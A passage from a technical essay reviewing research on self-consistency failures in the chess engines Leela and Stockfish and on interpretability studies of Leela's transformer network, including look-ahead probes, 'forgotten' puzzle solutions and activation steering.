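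A small initial difference is enough to cause the remaining violations. The plane that marks Black's turn can slightly shift the network's priors and values. This usually has little effect on the final score, but it can change which move has the most visits if two moves are almost level when the search ends. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the best move's Q jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 when B overtakes A at around the 22nd visit. If one search stops just before this and the other just after, their scores can differ by 0.20 even though their trees are almost identical.

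## More nodes, targeted positions and a different engine, 2023 to 2025

If violations arise because a search stops too early, a longer search should remove them. Fluri and colleagues tested this with the recommended-move check, which compares Leela's scores before and after the move it recommends. They ran the check on positions from human games, using searches of 1 to 3,200 nodes.

### Violations from 1 to 3,200 nodes

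| Difference | 1 node | 100 nodes | 200 nodes | 400 nodes | 800 nodes | 1,600 nodes | 3,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| > 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| > 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| > 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| > 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.02% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| > 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
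| > 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Every increase in nodes made Leela more consistent, and even a short search removed most of the worst contradictions. Between 1 and 100 nodes, differences above 1.0 became about 50 times rarer, while the number of differences above 0.05 fell by less than half. At 3,200 nodes, about one recommended move in 3,300 still changed the score by more than 0.25.

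The one-node column is less certain than the others. After one node the program has evaluated only the position itself, so no move has a score of its own yet, and the number it returned probably came straight from the value head. Fluri and colleagues posted the paper in June 2023 and revised it in October, and the share of one-node differences above 0.25 rose from 4.5% in the first version to 11.2% in the revision. The figures from 100 nodes up hardly changed.

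Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the violation rates fall along nearly straight lines. This means that the rate is roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ, where n is the number of nodes and the exponent a says how steep the line is. From 400 to 3,200 nodes the budget grows eightfold. Differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of three, so

a = ln 3 / ln 8 = 0.53.

The same calculation for the other thresholds gives steeper lines. The last column shows how many times more nodes it would take to make violations ten times rarer.

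| Threshold | Fall from 400 to 3,200 nodes | Exponent a | Nodes for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 times | 0.53 | 78 times as many |
| 0.1 | 5.2 times | 0.79 | 18 times as many |
| 0.25 | 6.7 times | 0.91 | 12 times as many |

Very low rates therefore require many nodes. If the trend continued, Leela would need almost 9 million nodes per position to bring the rate of differences above 0.05 down to one in 1,000. It would need about 130,000 to bring the rate of differences above 0.25 down to one in 100,000.

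The second estimate is much rougher than it looks, because the published percentages are rounded. A rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and 0.03% could be 0.025% to 0.035%. The rate could therefore have fallen by a factor of 4.3 to 10, which puts the exponent between 0.70 and 1.11 and the required search between 60,000 and 500,000 nodes. Chance matters less, because if each column covers 400,000 positions, 0.03% is about 120 of them, with a typical random error of 9%. Above 0.5, the longer searches have too few violations to calculate a trend.

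The trend may also change beyond 3,200 nodes, where there are no measurements. Leela's exploration constant starts to grow noticeably after a few thousand visits, which makes the averages converge more slowly.

The table also shows how quickly the differences shrink as nodes are added. With 100 nodes, 7.7% of the differences exceeded 0.1. The share above 0.05 fell to 7.7% at about 2,500 nodes, so halving the size of these differences took about 25 times as many nodes. For the rarer, larger differences, 0.07% exceeded 0.5 with 100 nodes and 0.06% exceeded 0.25 with 1,600, so halving their size took about 16 times as many.

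That is slower than it would be if the only error came from averaging near the root. By the earlier estimate, the averaging error at one level of the tree shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many nodes should halve it. The remaining differences probably come from positions deeper in the tree, which get few visits even in a long search, or from network errors that affect many positions at once.

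### A genetic algorithm for finding inconsistent boards

Large violations are so rare that nearly all randomly sampled boards have nothing wrong with them. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm to search for boards with large violations. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate boards and repeatedly selects the best, mixes them and makes small random changes. It needs only Leela's scores, not access to the network's weights.

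They applied it to pawnless boards like those in the rotation check:

1. The program creates 1,000 random boards.
2. Leela scores each board and the same board after a half turn. The difference between the two scores is the board's fitness, so the least consistent boards are the fittest.
3. The program selects parents by "tournament", which usually means drawing a random group of boards and keeping the fittest one. Here a group was apparently 10% of the population.
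4. It pairs up the parents at random and exchanges some of their pieces (crossover). If both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, for example, the two knights and the two bishops can trade places.
5. It makes one random change to each board (mutation).
6. It goes back to the scoring step. After 20 generations, or earlier if a stopping rule applies, it starts again with 1,000 new boards.

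A mutation can move one piece to any empty square or to a neighboring one, make a legal move without a capture, change whose turn it is, or replace a piece with another kind for both players. It can also rotate or reflect the whole board. A quarter turn or a reflection produces a new pair of boards to compare, but a half turn only swaps the two boards already in the comparison.

Suppose Leela scores a board at 0.30 and the same board after a half turn at 0.22. The board's fitness is the difference, 0.08. A mutation then moves a knight by one square, and the scores become 0.35 and 0.05. The new board has a fitness of 0.30, so it is much more likely to become a parent. The next generation will contain variations of it, some with even higher fitness.

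The program stopped after 50,000 boards, which is enough for two or three full runs of 20 generations. The table compares three repetitions of the whole experiment with 50,000 random boards, all at 1,600 nodes.

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random boards | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
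| Genetic algorithm, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | < 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The genetic algorithm found four to ten times as many differences above 0.5 as random sampling did, but only about 60% as many above 0.05. Run 1 found about 100 boards above 0.5 and run 2 about 250, a much larger gap than chance would produce if the boards were independent. Many of the boards in a run are probably close relatives of a few bad ancestors, so the number of boards overstates the number of separate weaknesses.

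### Did both methods use the same rotations?

Surprisingly, the genetic algorithm found fewer small inconsistencies than random sampling, even though it was designed to find inconsistent boards. This is probably because the two rows measure different things. The genetic algorithm compared each board only with its 180-degree rotation, whereas the main rotation check made seven comparisons per board, any of which could reveal an inconsistency.

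The published code doesn't show which rotations and reflections were used on the random boards at 1,600 nodes, because the user chooses them when starting luk-s's test program. The paper's two versions give a better clue. In the June version, 3.7% of random boards were above 0.05, 1.0% above 0.1, 0.08% above 0.25 and 0.01% above 0.5. In the October version, each figure was about four or five times as high, while the genetic algorithm's figures were nearly unchanged. We would expect this if the June test used only the half turn and the October test used all seven variants. Seven independent comparisons with a 3.7% chance each would give 23%, but comparisons of the same board overlap, so 15% is plausible.

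If that is right, the June row is the fair comparison, and the genetic algorithm found more than twice as many differences above 0.05 as random sampling and 20 to 50 times as many above 0.5. The June paper's headline figure was up to 40 times. That figure is also unreliable, since 0.01% of 50,000 boards is only about five.

The October row can also be compared with the main rotation check at 400 nodes. Searching four times as many nodes helped surprisingly little. The share of differences above 0.05 fell from 20.2% to 15.0%, and the share above 0.25 fell from 0.6% to 0.4%. For recommended moves, the corresponding shares fell from 19.5% to 10.5% and from 0.2% to 0.06%.

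This fits how the two checks work. The searches before and after a recommended move evaluate many of the same positions, and with more nodes both cover more of the important ones. When a position is rotated, every position in one search tree is a rotated copy of one the other search might reach, and the network can misjudge the two copies differently no matter how many nodes are searched.

### Stockfish under the same checks

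An engine that searches differently might fail in different places. Fluri and colleagues ran the four checks on two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one using its neural network and the other its older handwritten formula. Each version searched the number of nodes at which it had matched Leela's strength at 400 nodes. They also ran the handwritten version at the neural version's smaller node count.

| Check | Threshold | Neural network, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten formula, 4.1 million nodes | Handwritten formula, 81,000 nodes |
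|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | > 0.05 | 25.6% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Recommended move | > 0.25 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Exchange of sides | > 0.05 | 25.0% | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Exchange of sides | > 0.25 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | > 0.05 | 11.1% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| Forced move | > 0.25 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotation and reflection | > 0.05 | 7.5% | 3.7% | 25.9% |
| Rotation and reflection | > 0.25 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

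Comparing these percentages with Leela's doesn't show that Stockfish is less reliable. Stockfish 15.1 reports centipawns, which don't correspond evenly to results. A rise from −200 to +200 turns a likely loss into a likely win, while an equal rise from +200 to +600 changes little. Fluri and colleagues therefore used Stockfish's own formula to convert centipawns into chances of winning, drawing and losing, and calculated Q from those.

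But Stockfish's formula gives a 100% chance of winning once the advantage is large enough, whereas Leela gives a score of exactly 1 only to a win it has proved. Stockfish's scores therefore reach the ends of the scale more easily, and the differences between them are larger. Fluri and colleagues also saw the many extreme violations as a sign that Stockfish's formula was poorly calibrated, meaning that its percentages did not match how often such positions are won.

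The exchange of sides is an exception. Differences above 0.05 appeared in 0.4% of positions with Leela and in 25% with Stockfish's neural network. A stretched scale can hardly explain a 60-fold gap between the engines. The cause is how Stockfish searches, and a dispute over how to interpret such tests came to center on it.

The comparison between Stockfish's two versions is safer because both use the same scale. At equal playing strength, the older, handwritten formula produced fewer differences above 0.25 in all four checks. Either the formula itself is more consistent, or its much larger search corrects the errors. The larger search seems to be the reason, because in the rerun, with 81,000 nodes, the formula was about as inconsistent as the neural network on recommended moves and exchanged sides, and much worse on forced moves and rotations. Fluri and colleagues called this slight evidence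 that the number of nodes matters more than the quality of the evaluation. That seems fair for recommended moves and exchanged sides. But on rotated boards, replacing the formula with the neural network at the same number of nodes reduced differences above 0.25 from 12.4% to 3.6%, so evaluation clearly matters there.

The paper gives the larger budget as 4.1 million nodes where it describes the setup, but as 1.4 million where it explains the rerun. The first figure is probably correct, because the researchers also gave about four million in an online discussion of the work.

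Stockfish's consistency improved more slowly than Leela's, whichever figure for its larger node budget is correct. Increasing the budget from 81,000 to 4.1 million nodes cut the rate of large differences for recommended moves from 4.4% to 1.6%, giving an exponent of 0.26. If the larger budget was 1.4 million nodes, the exponent is 0.35. Leela's was about 0.91. Stockfish's handwritten formula is now only of historical interest, because Stockfish 16 removed it in June 2023, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

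### Metamorphic tests of Stockfish

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) used similar rules, which software testers call metamorphic relations, to test Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They reflected boards, swapped the sides and compared scores before and after the best move. They found "non-negligible deviations" for every rule, and showed that their program could also test Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

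One of their rules, which has no counterpart in the tests of Leela, is that a player's score shouldn't fall when a queen replaces that player's rook or bishop. This is nearly always true, but the queen can sometimes leave the opponent without a legal move, and the stalemate turns a win into a draw. The tests found very few violations of this rule.

Because they compared centipawns directly, they needed a definition of a violation that ignores small changes in decided positions. Two scores x and y violated a rule only if both of these were true:

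|x − y| > ε and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ.

Typical values were ε = 25 centipawns and δ = 0.25. Scores of 50 and 150 count as a violation because they differ by 100, which is half of their sum. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 also differ by 100, but they don't count because that is only 5% of their sum, and the player is winning easily either way.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the study in 2025, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, because they doubted two of its choices. Stockfish had searched to a depth of only ten half-moves, and many of the positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate puzzles. All four titled players they interviewed, two of them grandmasters, said a depth of ten was not enough for any purpose, and several wanted at least 25 or 30.

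Under the original conditions, they got nearly the same results. When the two sides traded places, 31% of positions violated the strictest version of the rule (10 centipawns and 5%) and 10% violated the loosest (100 centipawns and 50%). They then changed the depth and the positions. The table shows the resulting change in the violation rate, in percentage points, averaged over all thresholds.

| Conditions | Exchange of sides | Left-right reflection | After the best move |
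|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions, depth 15 or 20 | +6.9 | −1.9 | +5.9 |
| Only positions from real games, depth 20 | −7.7 | −6.9 | −7.2 |

Searching deeper did not help on the original positions, contrary to what Martin and colleagues had expected. It helped only on realistic positions. They then took 21,000 positions from Lichess games played at levels from amateur to top grandmaster. At depth 20, reflecting the board caused a violation in 3.4% of cases on average, and in almost none when ε was above 30 centipawns. Moving from Stockfish 15 to Stockfish 16 reduced the rates somewhat further.

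Whether a position fails can depend on the exact search depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the sides exchanged, it gave the same player an advantage of 2.17 pawns. The two scores agreed within the usual thresholds at every depth from 12 to 19, and again at 21.

Martin and colleagues had Stockfish analyze 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each and reported that, in every position, violations stopped appearing beyond some depth. This is encouraging, but it can't rule out later violations. In the Carlsen position, someone who had stopped at depth 19 would have drawn the same conclusion one step too early.

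### How the order of moves changes Stockfish's score

The explanation for these differences predates both studies. On a forum for chess programmers, tissatussa asked in *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed* why Stockfish gave different scores to a position and its color-reversed copy. Other members had Stockfish evaluate the position, its reflection and the color-reversed copies of both without any search. All four got exactly the same score for the player to move, so the difference had to come from the search.

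Stockfish lists the legal moves by going through the squares in a fixed order, so reversing the board changes the order of the moves. In pure alpha-beta search, this would affect only the speed, because the result always equals the minimax value. But Stockfish searches moves late in the list less deeply. Suppose two moves look equally good at first, and one is a sacrifice that gains an advantage eight half-moves later. If the sacrifice is first in the list, Stockfish searches it to full depth and finds the gain. If it comes late, the shortened search may stop before the gain appears, which would lower the score.

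Martin and colleagues tested this by changing Stockfish's code to list the moves of a position and its transformed copy in matching order. They counted a difference as explained if the change removed it completely. These are the results for the exchange of sides, in pawns. The Lichess positions exclude those where castling was possible.

| Positions | Depth | Average difference | Median difference | Explained by move order |
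|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 3.23 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Random | 20 | 3.66 | 0 | 10% |
| Lichess | 10 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Lichess | 20 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 5% |

At depth 10, move order is clearly the main cause of the differences. At depth 20, it fully explains very few of them, although about half shrank to less than 0.4 pawns when the move order matched.

The median difference falls with depth while the average rises, so a few very large differences must be pulling the average up. They come from positions where Stockfish found a forced mate on one board but not on the other. Such positions made up more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions. Matching the move order reduced the difference to below 0.4 pawns in 60% of the Lichess cases. Martin and colleagues had no explanation for the rest, about 0.2% of the Lichess positions.

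### Bug or feature?

Martin and colleagues concluded that the inconsistencies are "a feature, not a bug", and wrote that the original study "certainly drew incorrect conclusions" in claiming numerous faults. They argued that the order of moves has to be arbitrary at the start, when the engine has no information about them, and that making it symmetric would take computing time without winning any games. They also argued that an engine is meant to give a good evaluation at the end of a long search, not at each depth along the way, and that Stockfish's developers had shown almost no interest in the reported violations.

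Much of this is right. It is a good argument against asking the Stockfish team to fix anything, and results at depth ten are weak evidence about the scores that serious players use. But it doesn't make the scores correct. If a position and its color-reversed copy get +0.66 and +2.17 for the same player, at least one score is wrong by at least 0.75 pawns, even if the code did what its programmers intended. Méndez and colleagues asked whether the output can be trusted, while Martin and colleagues mostly addressed whether the code needs repair.

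Their results also fit poorly with the strongest form of their conclusion, that they found no realistic positions with discrepancies at large depths. The Carlsen position is realistic, and so are the Lichess positions where Stockfish found a mate on only one of two equivalent boards at depth 20. They may not consider depth 20 large, but one of the players they interviewed said that the analysis on Chess.com runs to depth 18, so ordinary users do see scores from about that depth.

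Comparisons of this kind can also reveal bugs. In the discussion that tissatussa started, a Komodo programmer described testing the engine's evaluation on flipped boards. The test exposed a mistake in how Komodo handled a queen and a rook lined up behind a pawn. The code examined only one of the two pieces, depending on the board's orientation. The programmer fixed the mistake but said such repairs rarely add much Elo.

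### Does the argument apply to Leela?

The move-order explanation mostly doesn't apply to Leela, because Leela doesn't search moves less deeply when they come late in a list. It selects moves by their prior, Q and visits, so the order in which they are listed matters only in an exact tie.

The exchange check supports this, because Leela's input format nearly always leads to almost the same score for both versions of a position. The network itself gives different outputs for rotated boards, and reordering the moves would not change that. Go players noticed the same thing in Leela Zero, the Go engine from which Leela descends. One user in the forum discussion *Minor AI Bug* found different winning chances for symmetric boards, and another pointed out that the network receives different input for each. The second user considered the difference unimportant as long as it usually stayed below one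 percentage point.

The forced-move and recommended-move failures are closer to what Martin and colleagues describe, because many of them may come from averaging in a short search, which is part of the design and could be called a feature. The rook move to e8 that allowed mate is harder to excuse this way, because Leela would have played it.

Their complaint about artificial positions applies only to the rotation check, because the other three checks used positions from master games. In the online discussion of the tests, the chess player who had questioned whether Leela was superhuman at these node counts also asked how many positions in the node-count experiment were artificial. The researchers answered that all of them came from master games.

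The same player argued that the searches were too short, which is equivalent to the complaint about depth ten. On an ordinary home graphics card, the player's copy of Leela found the winning rook move in both versions of one published example after about 12,000 nodes, or a few seconds. In another example, Leela at first gave a bishop move a winning chance of about 81%, but after a bit more search it no longer ranked the move among the best few. The player asked why anyone would spend days of computing on hundreds of thousands of positions but not a few seconds on each one.

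This is good advice for someone analyzing a single game, but it is weaker as a criticism of the measured rates. The researchers picked these examples because Leela fails on them at 400 nodes, so unsurprisingly many of the failures disappear in a longer search. Measuring how often Leela contradicts itself at 12,000 nodes would require testing a fresh sample at that length, and some other positions would probably fail. If the trend between 400 and 3,200 nodes continued to 12,000, about 3% of recommended moves would still change the score by more than 0.05, and about one in 11,000 would change it by more than 0.25.

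The player also reported that one of the failures on a board without pawns did not occur with a similar version of Leela, whose evaluation reflected the strength of a rook check within 125 nodes. The researchers replied that individual failures don't necessarily carry over between versions. Their early experiments suggested that the overall results would be similar, but they had not tested this properly.

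The network in all these experiments was mostly convolutional, and nobody appears to have published the same checks for the transformer networks that Leela uses today. The transformers are much stronger without search, so their violation rates at low node counts may well be lower. They may not treat rotated boards more evenly, though, because they learn from the same kind of games, in which pawns nearly always give the board a direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on rotated boards and found that GPT-5.1's average error rose from about 362 centipawns to more than 2,500, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo remained far more consistent.

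## What Leela's network works out before any search, 2024 to 2026

The consistency checks test the whole engine, so a failure can come from the network's evaluations, the search's choice of positions to evaluate, or both. One way to separate the two is to study what the network calculates for a single position without search. Most of this research used the same network, a 15-layer Leela transformer that is older and weaker than BT4. For each of the 64 squares, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. At the end, the policy head calculates a move's prior from the lists for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

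### Signs of look-ahead

Suppose White can sacrifice a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and a white rook then mates on h4. The network might choose the knight move because its calculation includes the later rook move, or because such sacrifices near a king often work. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for traces of the rook move.

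The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They kept about 22,500 in which the network gave every correct move a prior of at least 50%, while a tiny Leela network gave each of those moves 10% or less. These puzzles are probably hard to solve by appearance alone. In each one, the player makes the first and third half-moves and the opponent makes the second.

They first damaged one piece of information at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a copy altered slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, for instance by adding a pawn. Then they ran the original again, but in one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered copy. If the winning move's prior p fell, that square held information the network needed. They measured the fall in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Replacing the square where the third half-move lands (h4 in the example) lowered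 the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to cut a prior from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, replacing the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

The second test tracked how information moves between squares. The network has 360 attention heads, each with a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much each square draws from every other. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. Setting the single weight that links those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads carry information along the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and seem to help work out what a piece would do from its future square.

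For the third test, Jenner and colleagues trained a small formula, called a probe, to read the third half-move's landing square from the network's numbers. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights. Most of its accuracy must therefore come from what the trained network had learned.

The first two tests gave similar results for the value head's estimated chance of winning. An evaluation made without search can therefore already include a tactic several half-moves deep. How often it does is unknown, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects were weaker, and the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

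*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. A probe could still predict the seventh, but only slightly better than chance. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. A future move's landing square mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to, and hardly at all when the future move was a recapture.

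Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network split its prior about evenly between two good first moves. Disturbing the third half-move of one line often raised the prior of the other line's first move, so both continuations affected the choice. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or elaborate pattern matching. A network that learned "knight sacrifice, then rook to the h-file" as a single pattern might also store the rook's landing square and depend on it. The distinction matters to users of the scores mainly in unfamiliar positions, where a general method should be more reliable than a collection of patterns.

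### Solutions that the last layers drop

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised late 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what happens to a solution as it passes through the network. They took the output of each layer, skipped the calculations of all later layers except for some rescaling, and fed the result to the policy head to get the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

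In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check. White must capture it with the h-pawn, and a rook then mates on h6. The table shows the probabilities of three moves. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Read after | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Layer 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| Layer 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
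| Layer 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| Layer 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Final layer | 88% | 0% | 0% |

The network solves this puzzle, but in others the correct move ranks first in an earlier layer and then drops. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. Their published counts imply about 450 forgotten puzzles among 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles.

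Of the 8,648 forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, 76.9% begin with a check and 77.9% begin with a capture. In 68.3% of cases, the network ranks a quiet move first instead.

An earlier layer could also find the right move by luck. In a tournament run by Sandmann and colleagues, the network played at only about 1,080 Elo when stopped after layer 10, compared with 2,270 for the full network. The early and middle layers favor aggressive moves, so they should sometimes pick a winning sacrifice just because it is aggressive. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy.

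They also cut the single attention weight from the earlier study and checked whether the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. In 2,068 puzzles where it had ranked first there and look-ahead appeared to be present, the move lost first place 29.9% of the time. Cutting the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the first head's other 4,095 weights instead displaced the move in 9.8% of the puzzles. Because information can take other routes, the 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often the network relied on look-ahead, but it may have guessed correctly by luck in many of the remaining puzzles.

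### Steering the network toward riskier moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers apply a learned preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They measured safety with terms from Stockfish 8's handwritten formula, such as the threats against a player's pieces. The later layers increasingly favored moves that reduced the opponent's threats and protected the player's own king.

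Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's own numbers partway through the calculation. They built the list as follows:

1. For every legal move, they calculated how much it reduced the opponent's threats, and averaged the reductions using the network's priors as weights.
2. They calculated which small change to the numbers after layer 13 would raise this average fastest. Averaging over all squares of 10,000 positions from computer games gave one direction, a list of 768 numbers.
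3. On each puzzle, they moved the numbers for every square in the opposite direction, by half their typical size, and let the last layer finish.

The list is the same for every position, so it contains no hint about a particular solution. Even so, the steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Choosing the settings on one half of the puzzles and testing on the other gave nearly the same result, and random directions helped far less.

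This is good evidence that caution keeps the network from choosing these moves. It is weaker evidence that steering recovers answers the network had already found, because the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a bolder network should do better on them whatever the reason for its earlier mistakes. The same boldness could easily lose points in ordinary games, which the experiment didn't test.

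Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar case in the stronger network BT4. White can mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4's policy gives this move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the figure for the mating move to 91.7%.

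Lin and colleagues attribute the hesitation to an exaggerated concern with defense. The pawn clearly matters, but there is less evidence that defense is the reason. When they artificially marked another square as open to attack by a rook, the pawn capture fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%. This is also only one position, and search would help immediately there, because it visits a move with a prior of 29% very early and Leela scores mate exactly.

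### What the value head says about the same puzzles

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy ranks highest. The network produces these two estimates by evaluating the position after each move separately. When it evaluates the puzzle position itself, neither the value head nor the policy identifies the win.

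| Average for the player to move | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Chance of drawing | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Chance of losing | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Chance of winning after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

For the forgotten puzzles, the average Q before the move is 0.216 − 0.363 = −0.15. After the correct move, it is at least 0.756 − 0.244 = +0.51, which assumes that every result other than a win is a loss. The raw network's score therefore rises by at least 0.66 on average after the winning move.

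Sandmann and colleagues showed that the policy and value heads are nevertheless consistent in one sense. If a player picks moves at random according to the policy, the chance of winning should equal the average chance after each move, weighted by the priors. For the forgotten puzzles this average is 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The correct move accounts for more than half of that average, but its average prior is only 16.9%, so the value head estimates the results of a player who usually misses the win.

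AlphaZero's training formula does not directly require this agreement, because the policy and the value have separate terms. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues found clear disagreements between the two in small networks for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four (*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, 2023). Their tic-tac-toe program played perfectly with search, yet its value head sometimes predicted a loss in a won position where the policy chose the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited.

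To fix this, they picked some training moves using the value head and, for each position, added the rotated, reflected or color-swapped copy whose score differed most from the original's. This cut the average squared error on a set of badly judged Connect Four endings from 2.36 to 1.29, out of a maximum of 4.

Grupen and colleagues' measure of disagreement between the policy and the values is harder to interpret. It compares the policy with probabilities proportional to e^v, where v is the value after each move. If one move wins and nine lose, this formula gives the winning move only 45% even when the values are perfect, so a policy that correctly gives it 100% still counts as partly misaligned. The value errors don't have this problem because they were checked against the exact results.

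### How much search repairs

Leela's policy learns to reproduce the visit shares of a search. The search itself might give these sacrifices few visits, in which case a policy that rates them low would have learned its training target correctly. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced the network's training data. Each search stopped once the visit shares had settled, after a median of 861 visits.

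On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have pushed the policy strongly toward the solution, so the policy's errors come from how the network generalizes from the positions it was trained on. In most of the 49 puzzles where the search failed, the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search gave that move few further visits.

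They then ran the engine with its default settings and counted a puzzle as solved if the engine's first move was correct. In a second version, the policy priors came from layer 13 instead of the final layer, while the value head stayed the same.

| Nodes | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
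| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | > 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | > 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

Search recovers nearly all the forgotten solutions, but the normal engine, which uses the final layer, needs roughly two to three times as many nodes to match the version that uses layer 13. This estimate comes from interpolating between the rows. The normal engine needs more nodes because the final layer lowers the median prior of the correct move to 16%, from 26% after layer 13, and search takes longer to find a move with a lower prior.

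The last layer added about 600 Elo in the tournament without search, so the forgotten puzzles are not a reason for Leela to drop it. They are by definition puzzles where the final policy fails, and the solved ones are those where it succeeds, so the one-node figures of 0% and 100% follow from how the puzzles were selected.

The results help separate the network's errors from the search's. At one node, all of these mistakes come from the network. By 800 nodes, the search has corrected 97.8% of them, which it can do because the value head usually evaluates the position correctly after the winning move is played. Haque and colleagues' endgame tests led to the same conclusion.

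### How this could make a score jump

A value head that recognizes a win only one move later could explain some of the failures in the recommended-move check. This is an inference, because Sandmann and colleagues didn't run that check.

With a single node, the effect can occur even when the policy makes no mistake. In the solved puzzles, where the network recommends the correct move, its average Q is 0.48 before the move and at least 0.77 after it. A rise of about 0.3 would count as a violation at the 0.25 threshold. This rise is for the player who has just moved, whereas averaging over the opponent's weaker replies makes that player's score too high before the move, so it should fall afterward.

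In a longer search, the move with the low prior would have to be the opponent's reply. Suppose Leela recommends a quiet move for White, and Black can refute it with a sacrifice that the policy underrates. Until the search explores the sacrifice, the value head's evaluation won't reflect the danger either. With the averages from the forgotten puzzles, White's score would be about +0.15 at first, then fall to −0.51 or lower once most of the search's visits go to Black's sacrifice.

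Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first search spends 240 of its 400 nodes on the quiet move and the second spends all 400 on the position after it. Interpolation from the table suggests that the engine would miss about 5% of such sacrifices with 240 nodes and just under 4% with 400. The first search would therefore miss, and the second find, only one or two in a hundred, producing a sudden jump. This is consistent with a check in which large violations are rare, but it doesn't show how many of those violations arise this way, because nobody knows how often master positions contain such a refutation.

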